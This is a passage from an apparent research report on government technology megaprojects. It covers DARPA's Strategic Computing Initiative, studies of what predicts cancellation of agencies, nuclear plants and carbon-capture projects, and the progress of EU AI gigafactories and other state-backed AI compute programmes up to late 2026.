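The Strategic Computing Initiative was larger, and its parts depended more on one another. Its main history is Roland and Shiman (2002), *Strategic Computing*, which DARPA commissioned and then stopped paying for. Robert Kahn, who ran the agency's computing office, wanted to fund chips, computer designs and AI because he thought all three were ready for rapid progress, but he refused to predict the results. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, believed that Congress would pay only for something it could picture, so he insisted on military applications with target dates.

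The October 1983 plan combined the two approaches in a pyramid. Better chips would make new computer designs possible, those computers would run AI software for vision, speech, language and expert advice, and the software would run three military systems. Managers of the military systems had to start work before the layers below them existed, and the plan did not explain how they would get new technology as it became available. Roland and Shiman regard this as the programme's central weakness.

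| System | Goal | Result | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous land vehicle, for the Army | Cross 50 km of open country at up to 60 km/h and report what it found | Drove on a road at up to 20 km/h in 1987 | DARPA cancelled it in April 1988 |
| Pilot's associate, for the Air Force | Advise a pilot during a mission | Handled a simulated mission in 1988, at one-sixth of the necessary speed | Final demonstration in 1992, never in service |
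| Battle management, for the Navy | Help commanders track forces and plan operations | Cut a 15-hour planning task to 90 minutes by 1987 | The Navy took it over |

The land vehicle failed to reach the original goal but met the targets for its demonstrations. Its cameras had trouble with shadows, low sun and dirt on the tarmac, and Martin Marietta, the contractor, needed different software for flat roads, hills and bends. Public demonstrations left the company little time for experiments, so it used whatever would work for each demonstration. In November 1987 the vehicle averaged 14 km/h, 4 km/h more than required. The next day Takeo Kanade, a vision researcher on a visiting review panel, complained that the project was "too much demo-driven".

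DARPA then dropped the vehicle's milestones and kept it as a test bed for researchers, few of whom used it. The Army showed little interest, and one officer objected that a huge, slow vehicle painted white would be an easy target. DARPA ended the project days after its main supporter, Clinton Kelly, left the agency. Phase one had cost just over $13 million, a small enough sum that officials could end the project without asking Congress.

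Accounts differ on why the pilot's associate fell short. The Good Science Project, a research-policy group, says that the Air Force was so pleased with the 1988 demonstration that it moved the system towards use in real aircraft, but that the technology proved inadequate for tasks such as recognising an enemy's manoeuvres. Roland and Shiman say that DARPA ordered this move under political pressure to deliver products, and that the contractor switched to safer, less capable technology. Both may be right, since a rushed schedule would have exposed the gaps sooner. Officials declared the final version a success, but Carl Lizza, the Air Force officer who had managed much of the work, considered it a failure.

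Battle management benefited because its customer, the Navy, helped build it. The Navy set up a test room at its Pacific headquarters, supplied it with the same data as the real command centre, and let officers try each version. The planning software also relied on rules that experienced staff could explain to programmers, whereas nobody could write down all the rules for recognising a road.

### How new managers changed the goal

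Cooper, Kahn and Lynn Conway, who had turned Kahn's ideas into the 1983 plan, all left DARPA within a few months in 1985. DARPA had seven directors, one of them acting, during the programme's ten years. According to Roland and Shiman, the programme tried at least eight management schemes, and none lasted long.

Congress shrank the Strategic Computing Initiative but did not end it. The 1985 Gramm-Rudman deficit law forced cuts across the government, and because President Reagan exempted missile defence, programmes like this one had to absorb more of them. The office in charge of new computer designs had hoped to spend $40 million in 1986 but got $24 million, then $20 million the next year. The missile defence programme made up some of the shortfall in return for technical help.

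The cuts to AI came mostly from within DARPA. In November 1987 the agency put Jack Schwartz, a mathematician from New York University, in charge of its computing office. He thought that AI programs that worked on small problems broke down on larger ones, and that the missing ideas could not be bought. He compared the effort to rowing to the moon. Combined spending on AI and robotics in his office fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. But he raised the budget for speech recognition, which was making measurable progress, and started research on neural networks.

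Schwartz's decision is consistent with the idea that people protect projects they have approved themselves, since he had not approved this one. But he was not impartial. He had designed parallel computers at his university, and he moved money from AI to parallel computers.

Stephen Squires, who had been at DARPA throughout, did more than any other official to change the programme's purpose. He managed the work on parallel computers, which divide a problem among many processors. He gave small sums to many designs and larger ones to those that worked, then bought early machines for researchers to use. The best known was the Connection Machine, which had about 65,000 simple processors. Squires found that computers meant for AI were also good at scientific calculation, and by 1987 he was proposing a new programme to reach a trillion operations a second, mainly for problems such as aircraft design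 and the behaviour of materials.

In 1989 Squires drafted a second five-year plan for Strategic Computing, but DARPA never released it. The annual reports had stopped in 1988, and in March 1990 the agency's director, Craig Fields, testified to Congress about the budget without mentioning the programme by name. In December 1991 President George H. W. Bush signed a law creating a government-wide effort in high-performance computing, which took over Squires's goals and methods. Strategic Computing remained a budget category until 30 June 1993. DARPA's managers had changed the programme's goal to fit what their research had produced, whereas politicians who change a goal usually do it to protect a construction project, as Cohen and Noll described.

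The new purpose also let everyone avoid an official verdict on the old one. The General Accounting Office reported in May 1993 that DARPA had put too much emphasis on hardware and favoured two computer makers, and Squires lost his post that August. Congress never asked what had become of the intelligent machines it had paid for. The official who inherited DARPA's contract for a history withdrew support because he feared that a favourable account would look like a whitewash and that the agency's enemies would use an unfavourable one. Japan's project was evaluated because it had a fixed end date, though the evaluation was friendly.

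### Did rivalry keep the American programme going?

Rivalry with Japan helped to start the Strategic Computing Initiative. Kahn used it to justify the spending in his first proposal, in September 1982, and a 1983 book by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, *The Fifth Generation*, alarmed Congress. A senior congressional aide urged Cooper to ask for substantially more than the $50 million he wanted for the first year. Cooper and Kahn had visited Japan and concluded that its researchers were far behind and on the wrong path. Cooper still used the argument about Japanese competition, and later admitted that "we trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies".

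Rivalry did much less to protect Strategic Computing's funding afterwards. The funding fell from $132 million in 1988 to less than $100 million in 1990, when the Fifth Generation still had two years to run. News that the Japanese project was disappointing cannot explain the American retreat from AI either, because Schwartz had made his cuts before most outsiders saw the project that way.

Fear of Japan did help the programme that replaced the Strategic Computing Initiative. By the late 1980s Japanese firms had taken much of the memory chip market, and American officials worried that supercomputers would be next. A White House report in 1987 warned that Japan and Europe threatened the American lead in high-performance computing. But officials who promoted the new programme in 1990 avoided arguments about competitiveness, because Bush's advisers disliked anything that resembled industrial policy.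 Fields lost his job as DARPA director that April, after the agency supported an American company in talks with Japanese investors. Rivalry probably made it easier to keep funding computers, but it favoured supercomputers, where Japan looked strong, over the kind of computers DARPA had first promised.

Britain's Alvey programme also began as a reply to Japan. It ran from 1983 to 1988 and cost about £350 million, of which the government paid £200 million and companies the rest. It funded joint projects between firms and universities on chips, software, expert systems and how people use computers, so no single machine could fail in public. In 1986 an official committee proposed a larger successor, but ministers preferred a much smaller national scheme alongside a European research programme. The Japanese project was still running when they decided. A fixed term makes a cutback like this more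 likely because supporters have to win new money to continue, whereas opponents of Clinch River or the Super Collider had to win a vote to stop the project.

### Did the two programmes simply fail?

Neither Strategic Computing nor the Fifth Generation project delivered what its sponsors advertised. No army received a vehicle that could scout on its own, and no Japanese company sold a successful line of inference machines. Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing "failed for want of connection", meaning that its parts never worked together as the pyramid required. They also think it probably spent its money as effectively as any government research programme, and more effectively than most. Because DARPA expects most of its projects to fail, they judge the programme partly by the value of the projects that succeeded.

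Some of the Strategic Computing Initiative's results were valuable. By 1989 a speech system could recognise a thousand words from any speaker with 94 per cent accuracy, at close to normal speed. In 1990 the military used DART, a planning program the initiative had funded, to move an army corps from Germany to the Persian Gulf. Roland and Shiman repeat a claim that DART's contribution to the war justified everything the initiative had spent on AI. The initiative also supported Mach, a Carnegie Mellon University operating system on which Apple later partly based the Mac's. DARPA estimated in 1988 that the initiative had helped produce 100 doctorates and 120 master's degrees in computer science.

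The programme's contribution to these benefits is hard to establish. The claim about DART is second-hand and leaves out what military planners would have done without it. Researchers had worked on speech recognition for years before 1983, partly with DARPA's money, and would probably have continued with less funding. In *Computer technology* (2003), a review of Roland and Shiman's book for Issues in Science and Technology, Alic thought it misleading to call the programme a failure, but he could find few civilian uses ten years after it ended. He noted that 90 per cent of the Connection Machines had gone to federal agencies or defence contractors. Their maker, Thinking Machines, filed for bankruptcy in 1994.

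In Japan, the clearest benefit was training. The New York Times reported that hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers learned advanced computer science through the project. Ishikawa counted about a hundred staff, so the larger figure presumably includes people at the companies that lent engineers to ICOT. ICOT's software fared worse. Shapiro had warned that it would die without continued support, and logic programming remained a specialist technique.

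Later progress in AI supports only part of what the two programmes attempted. Modern AI systems run on chips that do many calculations in parallel, so both governments were right to expect parallel computing to matter. But these systems learn from data instead of applying rules written by experts, and companies first developed most of the chips to draw graphics for computer games.

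## What predicts cancellation across many projects?

Identifying what predicts cancellation requires data on many programmes, including ones that survived. Nobody seems to have assembled such a dataset for government technology megaprojects. The closest substitutes cover American government agencies, abandoned infrastructure, nuclear plants and carbon capture projects. These datasets differ in what they count and in who decided to stop, so a predictor that appears in several of them is more reliable than one that appears in only one.

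### How to read a hazard rate

Several of these studies estimate a hazard rate, the yearly chance that a surviving programme ends. If the rate stays at 3 per cent, roughly the figure for Britain's major projects, 97 out of 100 programmes survive the first year. About 94 survive the second, because the 3 per cent now applies to 97 programmes. About 74 survive ten years (0.97^10), and about 54 survive 20.

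The rate can also change with age. Suppose the risk in ten successive years is 1, 2, 4, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 2 and 1 per cent. About 74 per cent of programmes again survive the ten years, but a programme in its fourth year is six times as likely to end as one in its first. A forecaster who knew only the ten-year figure would overestimate the risk for new programmes and underestimate it for those in their fourth year.

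Researchers usually report how much a condition multiplies the risk of cancellation. A programme can face double the usual risk and still be more likely than not to survive. For example, if a change of government raises the yearly risk from 3 per cent to 6, the chance of surviving the next five years falls from 86 per cent to 73.

### When opponents take power

Political scientists long believed that government agencies almost never end. An early count by Herbert Kaufman found that only 27 of 421 American agencies had ended, but he left out every agency created after 1923 that ended before 1973. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) avoided this by including every agency in the government's own manual that began between 1946 and 1997, apart from advisory, multilateral, educational and research bodies. Of these 426 agencies, 251 had ended by the end of 1997. Lewis gives the share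 as 62 per cent, although 251 out of 426 is 59 per cent. The agencies ended at an average rate of about 4 per cent a year.

For each year, Lewis compared the party in power with the party that had held power when the agency was created. A president from a different party than the one in office at the agency's creation raised the risk of termination by about 67 per cent. The risk was about twice as high when one party held both the House and the White House as when the parties shared them. It was highest when the party that had controlled both at the agency's creation had lost both to its opponents. Lewis puts that increase at 236 per cent, or about 3.4 times the risk. This may be too low, because he appears to have added effects that his model multiplies. Multiplying them gives nearly five times the risk.

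Agencies that Congress created by law were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action, since a president cannot abolish them alone. Lewis's estimates also imply that agencies designed to be temporary faced more than three times the usual risk of ending.

The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, fits the pattern. A Democratic Congress created it in 1972 and a Republican one abolished it in 1995. Republican leaders said they were closing it to save money, but many of their members resented its move into subjects such as health care.

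Lewis studied agencies, however, not projects, and his definition of an ending is broad. He counts an agency as dead if it lost its name, location and functions, even when most of its staff carried on elsewhere. Some of the endings he counts are therefore closer to redefinition than to cancellation.

*After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) studied individual programmes, which are a closer match to megaprojects. It followed about 2,000 American domestic programmes created between 1971 and 2003, and also found that changes in the party make-up of Congress strongly influenced how long programmes lasted. Most of these programmes distribute grants or services, so ending them, unlike cancelling many megaprojects, does not leave unfinished construction.

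### Age, deficits and bad results

Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, proposed that an agency's risk of being closed starts near zero, rises as failures accumulate, and falls once the worst agencies have gone. They argued that politicians learn about an agency mainly from rare, visible failures. Because closing an agency is expensive and hard to undo, politicians wait until they have seen enough failures. One competing theory held that young agencies are the most vulnerable because they have not yet won over the groups they serve, and another that they are the safest because the coalition that created them is still in power.

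They tested this on 398 of the agencies, after removing the temporary ones, and the risk did rise and then fall. They place the peak at five years in the abstract but at 12 in the conclusion, and in one of their models the risk is about as high in the second year as in the fifth. The sample contains only 227 deaths, too few to identify the peak year precisely.

Agencies were also less likely to end when the federal deficit was high. An agency that faced a large deficit throughout its life was over 15 percentage points more likely to survive 50 years than one that faced a surplus. Carpenter and Lewis attribute this to the upfront cost of closing an agency, which includes severance pay, relocation and the transfer of its duties. But the effect shrank when they controlled for the number of new agencies each year, and in one of their three models it was no longer statistically significant. A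 deficit may threaten a large construction project more than an agency, because stopping construction saves money almost at once.

Carpenter and Lewis did not test whether terminations follow soon after visible failures, as their theory predicts. Some evidence on performance comes from the Program Assessment Rating Tool, which President George W. Bush's administration introduced in its budget for 2004. White House budget officials answered yes-or-no questions about each programme's purpose, planning, management and results, and converted the answers into a grade from effective to ineffective.

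*What drives program terminations for the federal government?* (Kasdin and McCann, 2022) surveyed current and former budget officials and congressional staff, and compared programmes' grades with what happened to them. Poor grades did not seem to make termination more likely, but the president's budget request and changes of party control in Congress did. The effect of the request is hard to interpret, because presidents may be more likely to propose ending programmes that are already in trouble. The grades are also a crude measure of technology programmes, since a reactor can have a clear purpose and good managers and still not work. Even so, the finding is consistent with the British record, where most projects that ministers closed early did not have the worst rating.

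### Megaprojects that stopped during construction

Juarez Cornelio, Sainati and Locatelli (2023), in *Digging in the megaproject's graveyard*, used news reports, official websites and academic papers to study 30 megaprojects that stopped after construction had begun. They sorted the reasons for stopping into six groups: socio-political, environmental, financial, regulatory, technological and events outside anyone's control. Socio-political reasons, mainly public or political opposition, were the most common, in 17 projects, followed by financial distress in 11.

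The researchers list three causes for each project, and socio-political causes appear in all 30 lists and financial distress in 26. These counts cannot show whether either cause makes cancellation more likely, because the sample has no completed projects for comparison. Late projects that governments finish also have political opponents and money problems, as Concorde did.

The sample is also lopsided. Eighteen of the 30 projects were nuclear plants, and 14 of those were in the United States, so the troubles of one industry in one country dominate the results. Two of the 18 were the breeder reactors at Clinch River and at Kalkar in West Germany, where the reactor was called SNR-300. The list gives SNR-300's end date as 1985, when builders finished it, although its owners did not give up on it until 1991.

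The research is more useful for understanding how projects end. Some decline slowly. Construction of a new reactor at the Virgil C. Summer plant in South Carolina began in March 2013. Late components added more than $1.2 billion to the cost, a bankruptcy followed, and the owners cancelled both new reactors in July 2017. Other projects end because of an outside event, as when Italy abandoned its Montalto di Castro nuclear plant after the Chernobyl accident led to a 1987 referendum on nuclear power.

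Governments made the final decision in most cases, even when private companies were paying. That decision can depend heavily on who is in office. President Barack Obama rejected the Keystone XL oil pipeline, Donald Trump granted its permit, and Joe Biden withdrew the permit in 2021. A one-party state can stop projects too. China began building the Xiaonanhai Dam on the Yangtze in 2012 and cancelled it in 2016, after the environment ministry barred construction in a nature reserve whose boundaries local officials had tried to redraw.

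Only two of the 30 lists include a technological cause, which the researchers define as the arrival of a better technology rather than the failure of a design. Their results are therefore of little use for understanding programmes such as the Fifth Generation project, whose main problem was technical progress elsewhere.

### Nuclear plants, built and unbuilt

American nuclear power allows a comparison between successful and unsuccessful projects, which Juarez Cornelio and colleagues could not make. Utilities publicly announced more than 200 nuclear projects between 1954 and 1996, and barely half of them ever generated power commercially. In *Power to the People or Regulatory Ratcheting?*, Berndt and Aldrich (2014) compared the places where companies tried to build and found that regulation, the ability of local people to act together, and features of the reactor itself best predicted the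 outcome. The data that Aldrich and Berndt (2016) later released cover 228 host communities and include each county's population and politics.

Comparing communities shows which plants were most at risk, but not why so many were cancelled in the same few years. Growth in electricity demand slowed across the whole country after 1973, so the slowdown cannot explain why one county's plant survived and another's did not. Regulation is also hard to separate from cost. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) notes that researchers still dispute how much licensing changes raised construction costs. Utilities made most of the decisions to cancel, and they answered to shareholders or ratepayers and could not rely on yearly funding from Congress.

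Kazlou, Cherp and Jewell (2024), in *Feasible deployment of carbon capture and storage*, calculated that 45 per cent of the nuclear capacity planned in the United States between 1972 and 1982 was never built. They use this as an optimistic guide to how many carbon-capture plans might fail. Aksoy, Böse and colleagues, in *Beyond Aggregate Failure Rates*, object that a single percentage leaves out when the trend in cancellations changed, what reasons the owners gave, and what the economy was doing. They are studying the 1970s cancellations reactor by reactor. The 45 per cent figure comes from a decade when growth in electricity demand slowed sharply, so it may be too high for a decade when demand is growing fast.

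### Carbon capture

Carbon capture and storage projects aim to separate carbon dioxide from the exhaust of power stations or factories and store it underground. Like breeder reactors and synthetic fuel plants, many of them use new technology, depend on public money and sell a product that has little market value without government support. Most have also failed.

*Explaining successful and failed investments in U.S. carbon capture and storage* (Abdulla, Hanna and colleagues, 2020) is the most detailed study. Two people separately scored 39 American projects on 12 attributes, including cost, technical readiness, promised jobs, local population and public opposition. The researchers used two statistical models to compare the scores with the projects' outcomes, and asked 14 experts to weigh the same attributes.

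Cost, technical readiness and the credibility of revenue mattered in both models and to the experts. Developers abandoned 13 of the 14 most expensive projects. They built the other, the Kemper plant in Mississippi, but switched it to natural gas without carbon capture. Projects did better when they had a contract to sell their carbon dioxide, usually to oil companies that pump it into old wells to force out more oil. Of the 15 industrial projects that succeeded, 11 had arranged such sales.

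Promised jobs did not protect projects. In one model, projects that offered more employment were more likely to fail, although the effect was not statistically significant. The experts also ranked jobs last of the 12 attributes. The researchers explain that the projects with the biggest job promises were also the most expensive and the riskiest. This is consistent with Cohen and Noll's argument that jobs protect a programme only once people hold them.

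Regulation ranked fourth among the predictors in both statistical models but seventh in the experts' ranking. The researchers' main example is FutureGen 2.0, a government-backed project to refit a coal plant in Illinois. It faced new rules for injecting carbon dioxide and several lawsuits that contributed to its delays.

Successful projects in the American sample relied less on government incentives than failed ones did. In *Determining the Success of Carbon Capture and Storage Projects*, Thronicker and Lange (2015) ranked projects around the world from cancelled to operating and also found that public funding did not make success more likely. They suggest that governments may subsidise projects too weak for private investors, or that companies may bring their weaker projects to the government. The second explanation would resemble Dewatripont and Maskin's model, in which a ministry attracts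 bad designs because it cannot refuse a second payment. Thronicker and Lange lacked the detailed funding data needed to tell which explanation is right.

Size is the clearest risk factor. Wang, Akimoto and Nemet (2021) estimated a hazard model for 263 carbon capture projects begun between 1995 and 2018. Each additional million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year that a project was designed to capture raised the risk that its owners would end it or put it on hold by nearly 50 per cent. If the same increase applies at every size, a plant designed for three million tonnes a year faces more than twice the risk of a plant designed for one million.

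The American study has too few projects to separate these causes well. It compares 39 projects on 12 attributes, and the expensive projects were usually also the novel and heavily subsidised ones. The researchers also left out 12 of the 51 American projects because they could not find enough documents. Twenty of the remaining 39 were built, so 49 per cent failed. If all 12 missing projects failed, the true figure is 61 per cent.

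Whatever a researcher chooses to count has a large effect on the failure rate.

| Source | What it counts | Meaning of failure | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis | US agencies created 1946–97 | Ended by the end of 1997 | 59% |
| Berndt and Aldrich | US nuclear projects announced 1954–96 | Never sold power | Almost half |
| Kazlou and colleagues | US nuclear capacity planned 1972–82 | Never built | 45% |
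| Kazlou and colleagues | Carbon-capture capacity planned worldwide, 1972–2018 | Never built | 88% |
| Abdulla and colleagues | 149 carbon-capture projects worldwide, due by 2020 | Ended or on indefinite hold | More than two-thirds |
| Abdulla and colleagues | 39 well-documented US carbon-capture projects | Not built | 49% |

The carbon-capture figures are higher when researchers count capacity instead of projects, which is consistent with large projects failing more often. The figures also include many projects whose developers paid for engineering studies but stopped before committing to construction, when leaving cost little. A government that has already started building faces a different decision, so the 88 per cent figure would greatly overstate its chance of stopping. Large size may make a project harder to start and also harder to stop once construction begins.

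### The cases against the predictors

The table compares 15 of the best-known programmes on the same predictors, with the eight cancelled programmes first. A sponsor counts as lost if the people or party whose support kept the programme funded had left office or changed sides before the decision. Opposition counts fully only if it was organised and could reach a legislature, court or regulator with the power to refuse money or permission. "Partly" covers cases that are mixed or open to argument.

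| Programme and outcome | Sponsor lost | High exit cost | Contracts widely spread | Usable second purpose | Original rationale collapsed | Organised opposition | Fixed term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US supersonic airliner, cancelled 1971 | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Clinch River, cancelled 1983 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Synthetic fuels, cancelled 1985 | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Partly | No |
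| MFTF-B fusion machine, cancelled 1986 | No | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Kalkar, cancelled 1991 | Partly | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Super Collider, cancelled 1993 | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Superphénix, cancelled 1997 | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Monju, cancelled 2016 | No | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Concorde, shrunk and finished | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
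| Space shuttle, redefined | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Space station, shrunk | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| National Ignition Facility, stretched | No | No | No | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| ITER, stretched | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Strategic Computing, redefined | Yes | No | No | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Fifth Generation, expired | No | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |

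Loss of a sponsor is the predictor of cancellation with the strongest support in the large datasets, since several studies of American agencies and programmes found that a change of party control raises the risk. The programmes in the table fit this pattern only loosely. Three of the eight cancelled programmes had clearly lost their sponsors, but Nixon still wanted the supersonic airliner when Congress ended it, and Japan's ministers gave up Monju without a change of government. Strategic Computing lost its founders but survived for years with a new goal. Nearly all the statistical evidence is American, so it is a weak guide to countries where one party stays in power for decades.

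Organised opposition is the best predictor in the table, because governments cancelled all five programmes that clearly faced it. The scoring partly guarantees this result, since opposition counted fully only if opponents had access to someone who could refuse the programme. Berndt and Aldrich's finding about collective action in American communities independently supports the result. Abdulla and colleagues found that public opposition mattered much less than cost for carbon capture projects, perhaps because many of them failed before building anything to oppose.

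The original rationale had collapsed for seven of the eight cancelled programmes, but also for Concorde, the shuttle and the Fifth Generation, which were not cancelled. A lost rationale may therefore be nearly necessary for cancellation, but governments often carry on without one. The carbon-capture results on credible revenue are the closest statistical test of this, because a project with no likely buyer has lost its commercial rationale. Kasdin and McCann's results on performance grades suggest that a poor official verdict may have no effect by itself.

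In the table, high exit costs and second purposes appear to protect programmes from cancellation. None of the three programmes with clearly high exit costs was cancelled, and neither was any of the three with a clear second purpose. Other supporting evidence is indirect. Agencies created by law, which are harder to abolish, lasted longer in Lewis's data, and carbon-capture projects did better when oil companies wanted their carbon dioxide. Nobody appears to have measured exit costs for a large set of public projects and followed what happened to the projects.

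Widely spread contracts are a poor predictor of whether a programme survives. Two of the cancelled programmes had them, and so did three of those that continued. They may have helped the space station in a close vote, but the carbon-capture study found no benefit from promised jobs, and Lewis found that agencies large enough to have their own line in the budget were not clearly safer.

A fixed term is the simplest predictor, since Lewis found that temporary agencies ended far more often than others. In the table, only the Fifth Generation project reached the end of its fixed term, and ITER's members can extend that project's term.

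The table is too small to settle any of this. If exit costs had no effect, all three programmes with high exit costs would still escape cancellation by chance about one time in 13. With seven predictors, each with similar odds, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one would look this good by luck. The cases are also not independent, because five of the eight cancelled programmes were American and ended within 23 years of each other. All the programmes are famous, so anyone who scores them already knows how they ended.

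## Are state-backed AI compute programmes delivering what was promised?

Most state-backed AI compute programmes are late, and the largest has not yet chosen its builders. By December 2026 governments had announced far more AI computing capacity than they had running. The AI programmes of the 1980s disappointed partly because their machines could not do what sponsors had described. Today's AI models work, and customers compete for the chips that run them. The current delays come from construction, grid power and finance.

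### Four kinds of state backing

A government can own AI computers, subsidise them, guarantee demand for them or endorse a private project. Official announcements often add these together, although the public's risk differs greatly between them.

JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany, is state-owned. The EU and German governments paid for it, so they carried the risk of overruns and could have stopped the work. India mainly subsidises access, paying part of the price when researchers and start-ups rent chips from private data centres.

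The EU's new "gigafactories" and Canada's latest pledge rely on guaranteed demand. Companies raise the money and build the data centres, while the government promises to buy some of the computing time or ensure that others do. If a company never finishes building, the government may lose only time.

Endorsement is the cheapest form of support a government can give. In January 2025 President Donald Trump hosted the launch of Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres, with the companies providing the money. A government cannot cancel a project it isn't funding, and it has little power to keep the project going if one of the companies leaves.

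### How much AI computing do states control?

Companies own most AI supercomputing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 machines built since 2019. Companies' share of these machines' total computing power rose from about 40 per cent in 2019 to about 80 per cent in 2025. They make up only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, and the data probably miss some secret government machines, so the public share of about a fifth is a rough estimate.

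Governments bought more, but the public share fell because companies increased their buying faster. The leading machine's performance doubled about every nine months. In March 2025 it was a private cluster of 200,000 chips built by Elon Musk's company xAI.

Analysts often measure AI computing in "H100-equivalents", after a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the world had more than 15 million of them. JUPITER has about 24,000, or less than 0.2 per cent of that total. It still ranked fifth in the November 2026 TOP500 list of supercomputers, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026), but most companies do not enter their AI clusters in that list.

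If fully built to their minimum size, the EU's seven planned gigafactories would together have 600,000 H100-equivalents, about 4 per cent of the world total in early 2026. The world total will be much larger by the time they open.

### The European Union's gigafactories

The European Commission announced the gigafactories in February 2025 as places where European companies, researchers and public bodies could train and run very large AI models. According to Lockwood, a supercomputing engineer who has tracked the bids, the original plan was to divide €20 billion among up to five consortia. By July 2026 the plan had grown to seven sites and €30 billion. *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that €10 billion of this would be public money and that the Commission hoped to attract the rest from private investors.

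An informal call for EU AI gigafactories drew 77 proposals, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*, and the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, called the response "overwhelming". But the proposals did not commit anyone to build, much as options on Concorde did not commit airlines to buy the aircraft.

The formal tender comes from the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), which buys supercomputers jointly for the EU and participating countries. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) divides the seven sites into two groups.

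| | Four medium sites | Three large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum chips at opening (H100-equivalents) | 25,000 each | 40,000 each |
| Minimum chips at full size | 75,000 each | 100,000 each |
| Minimum power for computing at full size | 120 MW each | 150 MW each |
| EU money for the first phase | €100 million each | €200 million each |
| EU money that may follow | Up to €400 million each | Up to €800 million each |
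| Deadline for bids in July 2026 | 12 November 2026 | 12 November 2026 |
| Deadline after the latest change | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |

The tender requires at least 100,000 H100-equivalents from only the three large sites, although the Associated Press reported that every site would have at least 100,000 cutting-edge chips. A newer chip counts as more than one H100, so a consortium could meet the minimum with far fewer than 100,000 of them. In 2025 the Commission had spoken of around 100,000 of the latest chips at each site, so the minimum size of each site has fallen, while the programme has gained two sites.

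In the first phase, a medium site would open with about as much computing power as JUPITER already has, and a large one with about 1.7 times as much. All seven sites together would start with 220,000 H100-equivalents, a little over a third of the minimum for the full build-out.

#### How the subsidy works

A consortium that wins an EU AI gigafactory contract raises the money for construction itself. It has up to 18 months from signing to build the first phase and pass a technical audit. Only then will the EU and the member states start paying, in instalments over five years, for a guaranteed share of the computing time. The law also allowed them to pay part of the equipment cost directly, but officials chose to buy computing time instead, according to *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) by the digital-policy think tank Open Future.

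EU purchases cannot exceed 17 per cent of what a consortium spends on computing equipment, and member states must at least match them. In June, EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026) described the public share as up to a third of the equipment cost. The consortium pays for the rest of the equipment, the buildings and the running costs.

This limit is hard to reconcile with the announced totals. For the EU to spend its full €5 billion, consortia would have to buy at least €29 billion of computing equipment (5 ÷ 0.17). That is almost all of the announced €30 billion, which presumably also has to cover buildings and power connections. Either the sites will cost considerably more than the Commission has announced, or the public contribution will stay below €10 billion even if every later budget provides the money.

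The EU has so far committed only €1 billion, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* when the tender opened. If the member states match that, firm public funding will total €2 billion, a fifth of the headline figure. The EU's other €4 billion depends on its 2028–2034 budget, which governments are still negotiating, and on the creation of a successor to EuroHPC JU. The contract will commit the EU only to the first phase, so it could let the expansion lapse without breaking a promise to the builders.

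This makes the gigafactories much cheaper to abandon than Concorde or a half-built reactor, because the public pays nothing to a consortium that fails to open its site, and there is no treaty partner to compensate. But the guarantee gives investors limited protection. At a medium site, the EU and the member states would together pay about €40 million a year in the first phase, while EuroHPC JU expects each gigafactory to eventually cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion.

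#### Dates that keep moving

In December 2025 officials postponed the start of the AI gigafactories tender to early 2026, according to Table.Media's *AI Gigafactories* (2025). The necessary EU law took effect on 20 January 2026, but the tender did not open until 30 July. EuroHPC JU then extended the deadline for bids from 12 November to 3 December.

Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported on 22 October that Europe had extended the deadline for AI gigafactory proposals after receiving no offers. This is weak evidence that companies had lost interest, because the original deadline was still three weeks away and bidders rarely submit such large proposals early.

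On 5 November EuroHPC JU extended the deadline for medium sites again, to 4 February 2027. Some member states needed more time to complete their budget procedures and commit their share, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). For technical reasons, EuroHPC JU also discarded all the bids and drafts already in its system and asked companies to resubmit them.

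Under the EU law quoted in EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories*, member states should have submitted these commitments before the tender opened. By June, EuroHPC JU was planning to accept provisional pledges at the opening and firm ones six weeks before the deadline. A few days before the original deadline, some governments had still not finished theirs. The delay therefore came at least partly from the public side of the partnership.

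The Commission expected to choose the winners by early 2027, with construction starting that year, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026) put the sites' opening in mid-2028. Those dates were based on bidding closing on 12 November. The medium sites have since been delayed by 12 weeks, so if nothing else changes they may not open until late 2028. Their expansion can begin only when the next EU budget provides money, and may then take another year.

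#### Who is bidding, and who will buy the time?

Agence Europe lists Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain as the countries with projects covered by the tender deadline for large sites. Portugal is offering up to €200 million for computing time at Sines, a port on its Atlantic coast, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026). That is the minimum a member state must contribute to match the EU's first-phase funding for a large site.

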